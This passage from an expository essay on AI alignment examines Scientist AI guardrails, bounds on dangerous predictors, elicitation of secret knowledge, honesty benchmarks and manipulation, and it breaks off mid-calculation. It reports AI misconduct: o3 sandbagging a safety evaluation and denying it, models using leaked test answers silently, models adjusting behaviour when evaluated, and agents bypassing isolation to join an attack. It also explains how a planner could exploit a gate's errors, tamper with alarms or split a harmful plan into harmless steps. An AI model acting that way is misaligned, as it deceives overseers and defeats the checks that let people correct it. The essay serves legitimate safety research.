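They give an example in which accuracy alone would leave room for steering. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's published forecast itself sets the chance of a step to the right, anywhere between a quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range comes true, so an accurate Predictor could steer the number anywhere. Consequence-invariance requires its forecasts to be mirror images around zero, so if it favours a step to the right at +3, it must favour a step to the left at −3.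 Steering the number to +5 from every starting point would require favouring the right at both, so the Predictor can't do it. It could still pull the number towards zero, because favouring the left above zero and the right below it is symmetric. The protection is partial, and it depends on how many such symmetries the world contains.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with a good objective, training might produce a dangerous Predictor before it gets close to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that a guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor itself expects to cause too much harm. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers still raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a rise in probability from 1 to 2 per cent increases the log-odds by about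 0.7.

They then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when developers set up the network at random, before training. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At any point in training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the share of Predictors in it that are dangerous. That share is never more than *C* × *R*, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the overall chance is also at most *C* × *R*.

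Suppose one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. The chance of getting one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection. The protection therefore depends on whether *R* and *C* are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this calculation only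 for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

In their more careful, geometric argument, each question is a direction in which a Predictor can be wrong. Suppose someone could ask a trillion questions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If errors spread evenly over all directions, then on average only one part in 100 million of the total error falls on those 10,000 questions. Predictors with a much larger share there are extremely rare. As for *C*, training has no signal that points towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

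The weak point is the assumption that errors are spread out. A human simulator wrongly approves every plan that would fool people, and because all these mistakes follow from one simple rule, ten thousand of them are no less likely than one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that are common among Predictors with similar scores. Their answer has to be that imitating people makes a Predictor less accurate. That is plausible for ordinary thefts, since owners eventually discover many of them and those discoveries appear in the data. It is less reassuring for a superhuman plan unlike anything people have ever uncovered.

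Nobody has yet built the full system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting software must achieve but not how to write it, and say nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They also have a simpler result that needs neither quantity. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and it is then safe if a guardrail using the posterior itself would be safe, but real training stops well before that limit.

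The design also affects whether honest AI can compete. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, because such models have learned to imitate people. Developers would therefore have to train a new system from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that this system could in principle match a language model's predictions with the same architecture, data and computing power, but they haven't tested this.

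### How both results can hold

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also cover systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI. The theorem therefore still applies if LawZero builds a predictor instead of an agent. The two results are compatible, because Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty, while Bengio and colleagues claim only that the probability of a dangerous Predictor is small.

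The impossibility theorem and Bengio and colleagues' method also make opposite assumptions about training. The theorem assumes that training doesn't distinguish between an honest AI and one that imitates the evaluator. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that does, because a Predictor that imitates people would depart from the posterior on the night with the screen. They also require training to give real weight to questions about safety. If developers can build such an objective, the theorem doesn't apply to their method. But if the practical version doesn't distinguish "the diamond is safe" from "people would say that the diamond is safe", the theorem's assumption holds again.

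A Bayesian system does have one advantage when the data leave this open, because its posterior can keep both interpretations, whereas the training methods in the theorem end up with one. Suppose the two readings of "safe" fit all the evidence equally well, and that one night the diamond is certainly safe under one reading and certainly gone under the other. The Predictor should then assign a 50 per cent probability to "safe", and a cautious owner would refuse to go ahead. Bengio and colleagues want ambiguity to show up as uncertainty like this. It would produce many false alarms, but these are much safer than confident mistakes.

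Finally, the bound concerns only harm, not whether the Predictor reveals everything it knows. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves ELK, since the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because hidden beliefs are dangerous only if they cause a pattern of wrong answers about harm, and such patterns should be rare. That would be enough for the sufficiency argument, since people need to know whether the plan will kill them but don't need to know everything else the AI knows.

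### Models trained to keep a secret

Experimenters can only score an AI's honesty if they know the right answer, so no experiment directly tests honesty on questions whose answers nobody can check. The nearest substitute is to give a model a secret and see whether somebody who doesn't know it can uncover it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while concealing it. One gave hints about a particular word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data. Another obeyed an instruction hidden in its prompt in a simple code called Base64, but refused to reveal it. The last gave advice that suited a user of one sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used their secrets. On tasks that required the secret,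 the models did about as well as ordinary models that had it written in the prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. This imitates people questioning a superhuman AI, where the questioner is less capable than the system it questions. When asked for a secret outright, the models often refused, and a refusal by itself didn't help the auditor guess.

One of the crudest methods worked best. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. In a variation, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep quiet seemed to have less effect. With these methods the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the hidden instruction and on the user's sex, which random guessing would get right half the time.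 The methods did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word, but results improved when the prompt asked for it in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues also tested two techniques for looking inside the models. One shows which words a model's internal activity favours halfway through its computation, and the other breaks that activity into parts that people can label. Both generally helped the auditor, though less than finishing the sentence did. A model may not need to represent its secret internally to refuse a direct question, so there may be nothing to read at that moment. In an earlier draft, the internal methods looked far better at finding the secret word because the training data contained little except the secret, which left unnaturally strong traces. The advantage shrank once Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much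 unrelated conversation.

These results matter for uncheckable answers because the auditor found many of the secrets without knowing them beforehand. They show that an auditor can sometimes uncover the truth even after a model denies it. But the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and the experimenters could confirm which guesses were right. If a superhuman AI completed the sentence "The factory will really produce", nobody would know whether it had revealed what it knew or made something up. The models had also learned to hide a fact that they used all the time. A human simulator isn't hiding anything in this sense, and when pressed for the truth it may repeat what people would believe.

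Cywiński and colleagues didn't test lie detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but these detectors face the same difficulty. To train one, developers need examples of lies they have already recognised. The detector could learn to spot statements that the model believes to be false, or statements that people would call lies. By Friedl and colleagues' reasoning, a perfect score on known lies doesn't show which it has learned. Developers would have more reason to trust a detector that also worked on kinds of lie that weren't in its training data, but they could measure this only with lies they eventually discovered.

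### Lying under pressure and owning up

A model that tells the truth in a calm conversation may still lie when given a reason to. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking models what they believe and then checking whether they contradict it under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories. Some examples give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others test whether it will stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims or write disinformation.

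This design separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests had mixed up. A model that sincerely believes a false date and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most leading models of the time did well on standard tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure. Simple changes to a model's internal activity while it was answering could make it more honest. The models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the result is still evidence against the hope that honesty comes automatically with knowledge.

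MASK is less relevant to answers that people can't check. It treats what a model says in a neutral setting as the model's belief, so a human simulator that always said what people would think, with or without pressure, could get a perfect score. The benchmark can't catch an AI that tells everybody the same comfortable falsehood, though it can catch one that tells inspectors one thing and its operators another.

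Developers have also tried to train models to admit misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept in which models report that they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts, even when the final output looks correct. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to disclose, on request, any violations it committed while producing its latest response.

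Such a habit would be very useful at the factory, because the sufficiency argument relies on ordinary questions like "Did you tamper with the cameras?", which an AI that had done so could answer honestly only by confessing. The AI may know what it did even when nobody else does. During training, though, developers can reliably reward a confession only if they can establish what the model did, for instance by reading its code. Whether the habit extends to misconduct that no one could discover is the ELK problem again. If a model can predict which violations its overseers will miss, and they reward it for denying those, training will teach it to confess only to the rest.

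Models without such training have sometimes concealed what they did. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. They also cite tests in which models used leaked information, such as the test cases for a coding problem, without mentioning it. People uncovered these cases because they had set up the situation or could inspect the result. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, models can now recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model's honesty in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will answer when it believes nobody can check.

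## What blocking actions on the answers does and does not prevent

Suppose the AI at the vaccine plant truthfully reports what it expects from any plan, including plans nobody can check. A person or program still has to act on its answers. The argument that honest answers and a veto are enough depends on having a way to stop harmful plans in time while letting useful ones through, and honesty alone doesn't provide that. An honest answer can be mistaken, and a planner can do things it never submits for approval.

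### Veto and selection

A gate can work by veto or by selection. With a veto, the planner proposes an action and the gate blocks it if harm is too likely, as Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero*. With selection, the gate compares many actions and picks the one with the best answers. The delegation chain is a form of selection, because the AI takes whichever action the last person in the chain likes best.

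The answers need to be more accurate if they are used to select a plan than if they are used only to veto plans. Suppose the plant has 1,000 possible plans for its waste. For 999 of them, the true chance of poisoning the river is 1 per cent, and the AI correctly predicts 1 per cent. For the remaining plan the true chance is 50 per cent, but the AI has overlooked something and honestly predicts 0.01 per cent. A veto on any plan with a predicted chance above 2 per cent would let all 1,000 through. If the planner then chose on unrelated grounds, such as cost, it would pick the bad plan about one time in 1,000. A gate that selected the plan with the lowest predicted harm would pick it every time.

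A veto only requires each answer to show correctly whether a plan crosses a limit, not to rank the safe plans or measure how much good they do. But it leaves the choice among permitted plans to the planner, so it depends more on what the planner wants. A planner that knew about the oversight and wanted to poison the river would propose the bad plan every time.

Bengio's work has moved from vetoing actions towards selecting them. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that predicting harm is enough to stop a bad action, so a predictor with no goals can already serve as a guardrail. His next step is to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

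That combined question can hide a large risk. Suppose one action has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the goal and a 90 per cent chance of being safe, while another has chances of 80 and 99.9 per cent. If success and safety are independent, the first action achieves both about 86 per cent of the time and the second about 80 per cent. An agent that picks the higher number would choose the first action, which a separate veto would have blocked because of its 10 per cent chance of harm.

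Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that asking a predictor for plans, and favouring those likely to succeed, might reproduce the dangers of an agent that maximises reward. If the goal is hard to reach safely, the search may also find a plan that exploits a loophole in the safety rule.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

The guardrail in the 2025 paper is a veto on the actions of some other AI. When that AI proposes an action, Scientist AI goes through three steps:

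1. It considers the plausible interpretations of the safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if that probability is above a set limit.

For example, a rule against "harmful discharge into the river" might refer to what leaves the plant's pipe or to what reaches the town downstream. The gate counts a violation under either reading. The procedure takes some written rule as given and doesn't address the harder question of what should count as harm.

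The plant can keep running after a rejection. A simpler AI with narrower abilities could run it instead, or the system could refer the decision to a person. When the stakes are high, a second copy of Scientist AI can check the first. Bengio and colleagues propose starting by adapting existing language models, which they admit are not perfectly reliable, and later replacing them with a system trained from scratch.

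They also address a loophole in the mathematics. The probability of harm given some premise is the chance that both occur, divided by the chance of the premise. Suppose a planner describes its plan on the premise that the plant runs at full output and uses no water. Both chances are zero, so any answer is as correct as any other, and an honest system could approve the plan without making a mistake. The guardrail should therefore reject impossible premises, and very improbable ones if harm could result.

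Even so, the 2025 paper doesn't claim that the guardrail guarantees safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. LawZero argued in 2026 that training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, but Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their finite dataset contains enough information for even a perfect Predictor to recognise the relevant hazards.

### The most cautious plausible theory

The gate also needs a rule for cases where several theories fit the data but give different estimates of the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people with equally plausible theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates may understate the danger if the member who is right is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, but in real life some alarming theories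 are barely credible, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory's estimate by its plausibility.

Suppose the plant wants to use a new coolant that will drain into the river, and the AI has three theories about what happens next. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior (probability given the data) | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coolant breaks down within hours | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
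| It lingers for weeks | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| It reacts with another pollutant to form a poison | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.0332, so the average risk is about 3.3 per cent. Under the cautious rule, the gate uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that is the third theory, whose estimate is 60 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, a gate that averages lets the coolant through and a cautious gate blocks it.

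The average is the better estimate for somebody who trusts the posteriors. The cautious rule has a different purpose, which is to avoid reading the risk as lower than it would be under the true theory. Let *w* be the true theory's posterior and *h* its chance of harm, and let *W* and *H* be the same quantities for the cautious theory. The cautious theory has the largest product, so

*w* × *h* ≤ *W* × *H*.

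With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so *w* ≥ *W*. Then *h* ≤ (*W*/*w*) × *H* ≤ *H*, so the true chance of harm is no greater than the gate's reading.

This proof assumes that the true theory is among those the AI considers, with a prior probability above zero, and that each observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. It doesn't specify how much data is enough, which matters because the gate's reading can change abruptly. If the poison theory's posterior were 0.4 per cent instead of 5, its product would be 0.0024, slightly less than the second theory's 0.0025. The reading would then fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, and the gate would let the coolant through even if the poison theory were true.

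### A bound for a changing world

An AI that acts in the world changes what it later observes, so its observations aren't independent draws from one source. Bengio and colleagues have a second rule for this case. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least a fraction *α* of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The gate then uses the highest estimate of harm among these theories.

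| *α* | Theories kept | Gate's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | The first | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | The first two | 1% |
| 0.05 | All three | 60% |

The poison theory counts only if *α* is 0.05 or less, so the choice of *α* determines whether the plant may use the coolant. To choose *α*, the builders first set *δ*, the chance of failure they will accept. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the gate's reading is never below the true risk of any action.

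The true theory produced the data, so the data are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share whose price is not expected to rise. If the chance of its price growing tenfold were more than one in ten, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting. As long as the true theory's posterior stays above *α*, the rule keeps that theory, so the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

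Nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, and for a detailed theory of the world it may be tiny. If it is one in a million and the builders accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, *α* must be below one in 100 million. The guarantee still holds, but the gate could then block the coolant because of theories that hardly anyone would take seriously, and it may approve almost nothing.

Bengio and colleagues found this trade-off in an experiment with a simulated ten-armed slot machine. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. They averaged the results over 10,000 rounds of up to 25 turns each. With a very small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail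 that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious rule from the simpler case was also very restrictive, although the experiment broke its assumptions.

They list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless. It is also hard to compute the posteriors and to find the cautious theory quickly enough to judge each action. A neural network would have to approximate both, and its errors might let harmful actions through. The proofs support a careful treatment of uncertainty, but they don't yet show that anyone can build a gate that is both safe and useful.

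### Small risks and harmless steps

One guardrail in the slot machine experiment was given the true theory, yet explosions were still frequent when the limit was 10 per cent. The limit applied to each turn separately. If every turn carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93 per cent.

If *n* independent actions each have a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the vaccine plant's AI takes 1,000 actions with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the chance is about 63 per cent. Harm could therefore be probable overall even if the gate correctly assessed the risk of every action it allowed.

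Builders can set a limit on the total risk for the whole period and divide it among the actions. Keeping the total below 1 per cent over 1,000 actions means limiting each action's risk to about 0.001 per cent. But a stricter limit makes overcaution worse, because a single far-fetched theory can easily push the estimated risk above 0.001 per cent. It is also very hard to test whether an AI's estimate of such a small risk is right.

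The total risk can be lower if the risks aren't independent. Suppose all 1,000 actions rely on the same pump, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the pump has a dangerous fault, and nothing else can go wrong. The total risk is then 0.1 per cent however many actions the AI takes. The gate must therefore take into account where the risks come from as well as how large they are.

Harmless steps can also combine into a harmful plan. The planner might order a solvent on Monday, replace a valve on Wednesday and change the cleaning schedule on Friday, which would release a toxic gas only if all three were done. A gate that checked the effects of each step separately would approve all of them.

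The obvious remedy is to ask what is likely to happen given everything the planner has done and will probably do next. Scientist AI should be able to make such a forecast, but it keeps no memory between questions, to guard against hidden long-term plans. The surrounding software therefore has to include the earlier steps in each question. The forecast also depends on assumptions about later checks. If it assumes the gate will block the change on Friday, the AI can honestly report that Monday's order is harmless. That is fine only if the gate really does check the last step and people can still stop it.

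### A planner that finds the gate's mistakes

Christiano and colleagues point out that a planner that searches for actions whose predicted futures look good to people may find some that look good only because they tamper with the cameras. This can happen even if the planner has no wish to deceive anybody.

Honest answers expose tampering that the AI knows about, but a planner searching for a plan that passes the gate can still find the AI's honest mistakes. Suppose the gate wrongly approves one in 10,000 variations of a harmful plan. A planner that submits one variation will almost certainly fail. If it can keep submitting new variations, and the results are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of success within 10,000 attempts. Builders can make this harder by hiding the gate's estimates from the planner and calling a person after a few rejections. Those measures help less if the planner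 can predict the gate's answers without submitting anything. Bengio and colleagues leave open the problem of ensuring that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Their cautious rule offers some protection against tampering with the evidence. Two theories might agree on everything except what "harm" refers to in the data. In the first, it means that harm has occurred, and in the second, that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can favour either theory, so a gate with a small enough *α* will keep both. If the planner proposes to disable the river's pollution alarm, the second theory predicts no recorded harm. Under the first, the tampering itself may count as harmful, in which case the gate blocks the plan because it uses the highest estimate.

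This works only until the first successful tampering. After that, the records will show no harm where harm occurred, and the data will start to favour the wrong theory. The gate therefore has to stop the first attempt, and one of its theories has to treat tampering as harmful.

### Harm from refusing, and actions outside the gate

Blocking an action can also hurt people. Suppose pressure is building in a tank at the plant, and the planner proposes to release some gas. There is a 2 per cent chance that the gas will injure someone, but if nobody acts, there is a 30 per cent chance that the tank will burst and injure people. A gate that rejects any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone will block the safer choice. The slot machine experiment doesn't capture this problem, because when the guardrail rejected every action, the round ended and no one was hurt.

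If the gate measured harm against doing nothing, much as Bengio and colleagues measure it against giving no answer, it would let the planner release the gas, because that lowers the risk. It would also allow some actions that would be unacceptable on an ordinary day, because when people are already in serious danger, such an action may add little to the total risk. Builders could require an action to pass both tests in normal conditions and let people decide in emergencies, but that works only if people have enough time to decide.

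A gate also can't block actions that never reach it. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack the previous month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better answers about proposed actions don't help if an agent can bypass the gate. The plant's builders would have to make sure that every order, message and piece of code goes through the gate, which is a problem of computer security.

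*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI guardrail as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls. People can also remove a guardrail. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could do this or tell an AI to fend for itself.

### Whether the evaluator keeps pace with the planner

As planners become more capable, they may come up with plans that the AI answering the questions can no longer judge. Christiano and Gabriel Alfour discussed this in writing in December 2022, and Conjecture, Alfour's AI safety company, later published the exchange.

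Christiano described a simple arrangement in which the planner and a supervisor are two parts of one model, with shared internals but separate outputs. The planner gets a high reward if people, with the supervisor's help, approve of what its plans would lead to. The supervisor gets a high reward if people judge its answers accurate. Both learn from the same data, and training shapes the shared internals to serve both.

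Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge plans up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day. It then gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous in the long run, which the supervisor approves. Christiano replied that the story leaves out how the planner gained this ability, and asked why the same mechanism wouldn't help the supervisor too.

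Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for teaching techniques and try ten before one worked. But in Christiano's arrangement, the supervisor also sees the results of all ten attempts. The same applies to tools. The planner may use a calculator only if doing so seems a good idea before anybody sees the result, and afterwards both parts know the result.

Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs. He reasoned that training could always produce a supervisor that reports those beliefs, and would produce a different supervisor only if that one scored better. The different supervisor could be a human simulator, but if the answers are honest, as we assume here in testing the gate, his argument is the stronger one on this point. When a single model both plans and answers questions, it can't easily base a plan on knowledge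 it lacks when answering.

Alfour also worried that the model might keep notes on the internet, rely on outside tools or write a successor, until most of the thinking took place outside the model and its own beliefs no longer mattered much. Christiano called this argument "buck-passing" because it explains why the first AI is hard to align by pointing to a second AI that is hard to align, without explaining what makes the second one hard. He compared the worry to somebody wondering, before the invention of writing, how writing would change human values, which people would have a long time to deal with. Alfour thought AI systems would change much faster, and Christiano answered that they would also get faster at solving the problem.

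Still, Christiano conceded that a model with even a pencil and paper can think in ways that it can't alone, and that the combination could deliberately disempower everyone without the model having "any kind of internal representation of that fact". If so, the model could honestly answer that it knows of no such plan. He also agreed that the usual technical methods, including looking inside the model, don't help with this risk. They ran out of time before settling how soon this risk would matter.

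The concession limits how much honest answers can help the gate. Builders could ask about the whole system, including its notes, tools and successors, but someone or something has to understand that system well enough to answer. Christiano's arrangement keeps the supervisor's understanding equal to the planner's only while the planning happens inside the model they share.

Bengio also wants one model to be both agent and guardrail. According to Wiblin's summary of his view, an agent trained separately might learn to trick its guardrail, while one trained jointly with it would have no such conflict. With a shared model, any information the agent has about a weakness is also available to the guardrail. But if the model misses a danger, both parts will miss it. An independent check might catch the mistake, though it could fall behind the agent, as Alfour feared.

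### What the planner may want

The planner's motives would hardly matter if the gate blocked every harmful plan, but they matter a great deal if it misses some. Suppose a well-meaning planner accidentally proposes a disastrous plan one time in 10,000, and the gate misses one in 100 disastrous plans. If the two mistakes are independent, a disaster gets through once in a million proposals. A planner that wants to do harm will search for a disastrous plan that the gate misses and submit only that, so the gate no longer reduces the risk a hundredfold, even though it makes the same mistakes as before.

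A planner that doesn't want to do harm can cause the same trouble if it cares only about finishing its task. If the gate would wrongly approve a plan for making vaccines that is much faster than the best permitted one, the planner has a reason to look for the gate's mistake. Carlsmith similarly points out that an AI with a rule against lying may find a way to take over without lying. Moving the rule from the AI's motives to an outside gate doesn't remove this problem.

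The planner therefore needs some motives, though these fall well short of concern for humanity's idealised values. It must not look for ways around the gate, and it should report any mistake it notices in the gate's answers and let people stop it when the gate has failed. An AI with a limited task and a firm commitment to honesty could have these motives without any view about what humanity would want after ideal reflection. If the planner lacked them, a better gate might still contain it for a while, but people would be relying on every check to hold against an AI that was trying to get past them.

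Builders could try to use the gate's judgements to instil such motives. In the simple version Christiano described to Alfour, people evaluate a sample of the planner's decisions with AI help. The evaluations must be good enough that any action the planner knows people would reject on reflection has a low expected reward. Training should then favour a planner that tries to take good actions. He said this could fail mainly because the evaluations are poor or because the planner behaves well only until conditions change. Bengio and colleagues also think that stronger guarantees would require limits on how the agent is built, and they suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent.

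Experiments with deliberately weak overseers might reveal a planner's motives before it becomes dangerous. Christiano described a test in which the overseer corrects an AI that cheats, but a clever enough AI can disable the overseer. If the AI behaved well until it could do this, and then succeeded on its first attempt, its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of good motives. Christiano thought such a result would persuade the leading companies to slow down if their own systems also seemed capable of a coup. Alfour expected people to dismiss it as a laboratory curiosity.

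A reassuring result would be harder to interpret. Christiano pointed out that language models have absorbed a lot of implicit human supervision from the internet. Such a model might behave well under an artificially weak overseer because it has learned what people would notice and punish. It might then misbehave only when its abilities exceed those of the people it learned from.

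## Whether judging harm and manipulation brings idealised values back in

A gate that blocks harmful plans needs an account of harm, and facts alone don't provide one. A surgeon and an attacker may both cut somebody open. An honest AI can report whether the person agreed and what the cut was for, but whether the benefit was worth the pain is a question of value. If people could make such judgments only by working out what they would want after ideal reflection, asking the AI ordinary questions would not be enough, and the second premise of the sufficiency argument would fail.

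In defence, Christiano and colleagues argue that once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. That is a good reason to reject a plan nobody asked for, but a weaker reason to refuse a change that somebody wants. It doesn't apply when the facts are clear but people disagree about how to value them.

### Changes to oneself, costs to a few and new kinds of being

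Maya, the owner of the vaccine plant, is losing her memory and wants an implant that would take over from some of her neurons. Christiano and colleagues list computers controlling people's neurons among the things that could lie behind a deceptively normal scene, but Maya has asked for the implant. We can tell the two situations apart by asking ordinary questions: whether she requested the implant, whether anyone else can send it signals, and whether a surgeon could remove it.

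It is harder to say whether the woman who wakes up is still Maya. The delegation chain replaces that question with the easier one of whether today's Maya would trust that woman to decide for her. Maya can answer that from her current values. Refusing the operation because its result would be a borderline case wouldn't keep her safe, since without it she will lose her memory.

Another implant might remove her fear of death or her attachment to her children. She would still be alive and healthy, and perhaps happier, so the defence would raise no alarm. She would have to judge for herself whether the change was growth or loss. People already make such judgements about drugs and religious conversion, and an AI can let her make this one without a theory of her idealised values. But a mistake could be permanent, because after the implant she may not miss what she has lost, and she will be the one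 who decides on the next change.

In the next case, everyone's condition is clear. A new vaccine will save 900 people in the valley and kill three who would otherwise have lived. The AI reports this truthfully, but somebody still has to decide whether to make the vaccine. A numerical limit on harm doesn't settle this, because people must first decide whether the lives saved can offset the deaths.

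For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that acts for one person, but they think nearly everything they say also applies to an AI that represents a firm, a bureaucracy or a neighbourhood. If the AI represented a neighbourhood, the vaccine decision would depend on how the neighbourhood makes decisions, and the neighbourhood may treat the three badly.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems. The normative problem is deciding what an AI's target should be. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what actions will do. The dynamic problem arises when the target changes over time. Honest answers help with the epistemic problem, especially with finding out what actions will do, but they do not help with the valley's normative problem.

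People in the valley may need to ask about more than life and health. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that the same technology can do good or harm depending on the institutions around it. If a few people own a system that replaces workers, and the workers get no income protection, output may rise while the workers lose security and bargaining power. With broad ownership and shorter working hours, the same system could make people better off in many ways. "Who will own it?" and "Who will lose their wages?" are still ordinary questions with clear answers.

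Weighing those answers requires values, but people's present values may be enough. Governments approve vaccines with rare fatal side effects without first working out what people would value after ideal reflection. Idealised values might not decide the case anyway, because CEV would give the AI no instruction if people's extrapolated values still conflicted strongly over the three deaths.

The defence has more trouble with a new kind of being. If the plant runs on millions of artificial minds, and nobody knows whether they can suffer, the defence would detect nothing wrong because every human in the valley is plainly alive, healthy and happy. Yet the plant may be doing more harm than all the valley's other businesses together. An AI that answers honestly can describe how the minds work and what they do to avoid certain states, but it can't say whether this counts as suffering that matters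 if people have no settled concept to apply.

Arbital considers a related question, whether CEV should extrapolate the wishes of all mammals as well as those of humans. It advises against this, partly because people could be wrong about how much mammals matter, and building the answer in would make the error permanent. If protecting animals is right, extrapolated humans should choose to protect them. The sufficiency argument similarly leaves the question to wiser people, but those people don't exist yet, and the artificial minds keep working in the meantime.

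For now, the valley could adopt a cautious rule, such as creating few of these minds and treating them as if they might suffer. That rule would come from present morality, not ideal reflection. It could also put the valley at a disadvantage, especially if rivals use such minds freely. Ordinary questions are therefore enough to prevent a massacre of people. Protecting other minds also requires a view about who else counts, and people may not realise they need one unless somebody thinks to ask.

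### An advertisement that works five years later

In each of those cases, people could at least trust their own reactions to the facts, but they can't if they have been manipulated. Christiano and colleagues' main example is a marketer whose ten-second advertisement leads a viewer to devote themselves to making paperclips five years later.

Suppose Maya is in the viewer's place. Every evening for five years she has eaten, slept, read and seen her friends, and nobody has threatened her or touched her brain. Each day she has good reason to trust the person she will be the next day, and every honest answer along the way is reassuring. Yet at the end of the five years Maya, who has the authority to say what the plant's profits are for, says "paperclips". Christiano and colleagues also mention a virus that barely affects people's behaviour in the short term but completely changes their long-term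 values.

Narrow elicitation misses these cases because an AI may attribute to chance whatever people can't model. It misses a machine nudging Bob towards the number 7 for the same reason. Maya has no theory of how ten seconds of film affects her opinions five years later, so an AI can truthfully tell her that nothing she would recognise as abnormal happened.

The obvious repair is to ask the AI whether anything she wouldn't approve of has influenced her decision. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they explore could get an honest answer to this more ambitious question. Asking it would also make the sufficiency argument much less distinctive, because her approval has to be judged after she understands the influence and has thought about it, which is already a question about her values on reflection.

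### Averaging over futures she had no reason to prefer

Their remedy relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it, not on anyone recognising it. The marketer could have shown Maya any of many advertisements, and beforehand she had no reason to prefer one to another, because she didn't know how any of them would affect her. Nearly all the possible Mayas who saw a different advertisement think a world of paperclips would be awful.

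Say there are 1,000 advertisements. After 999 of them, Maya would eventually rate the paperclip future at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the remaining one, she would rate it at 1. Her average rating is

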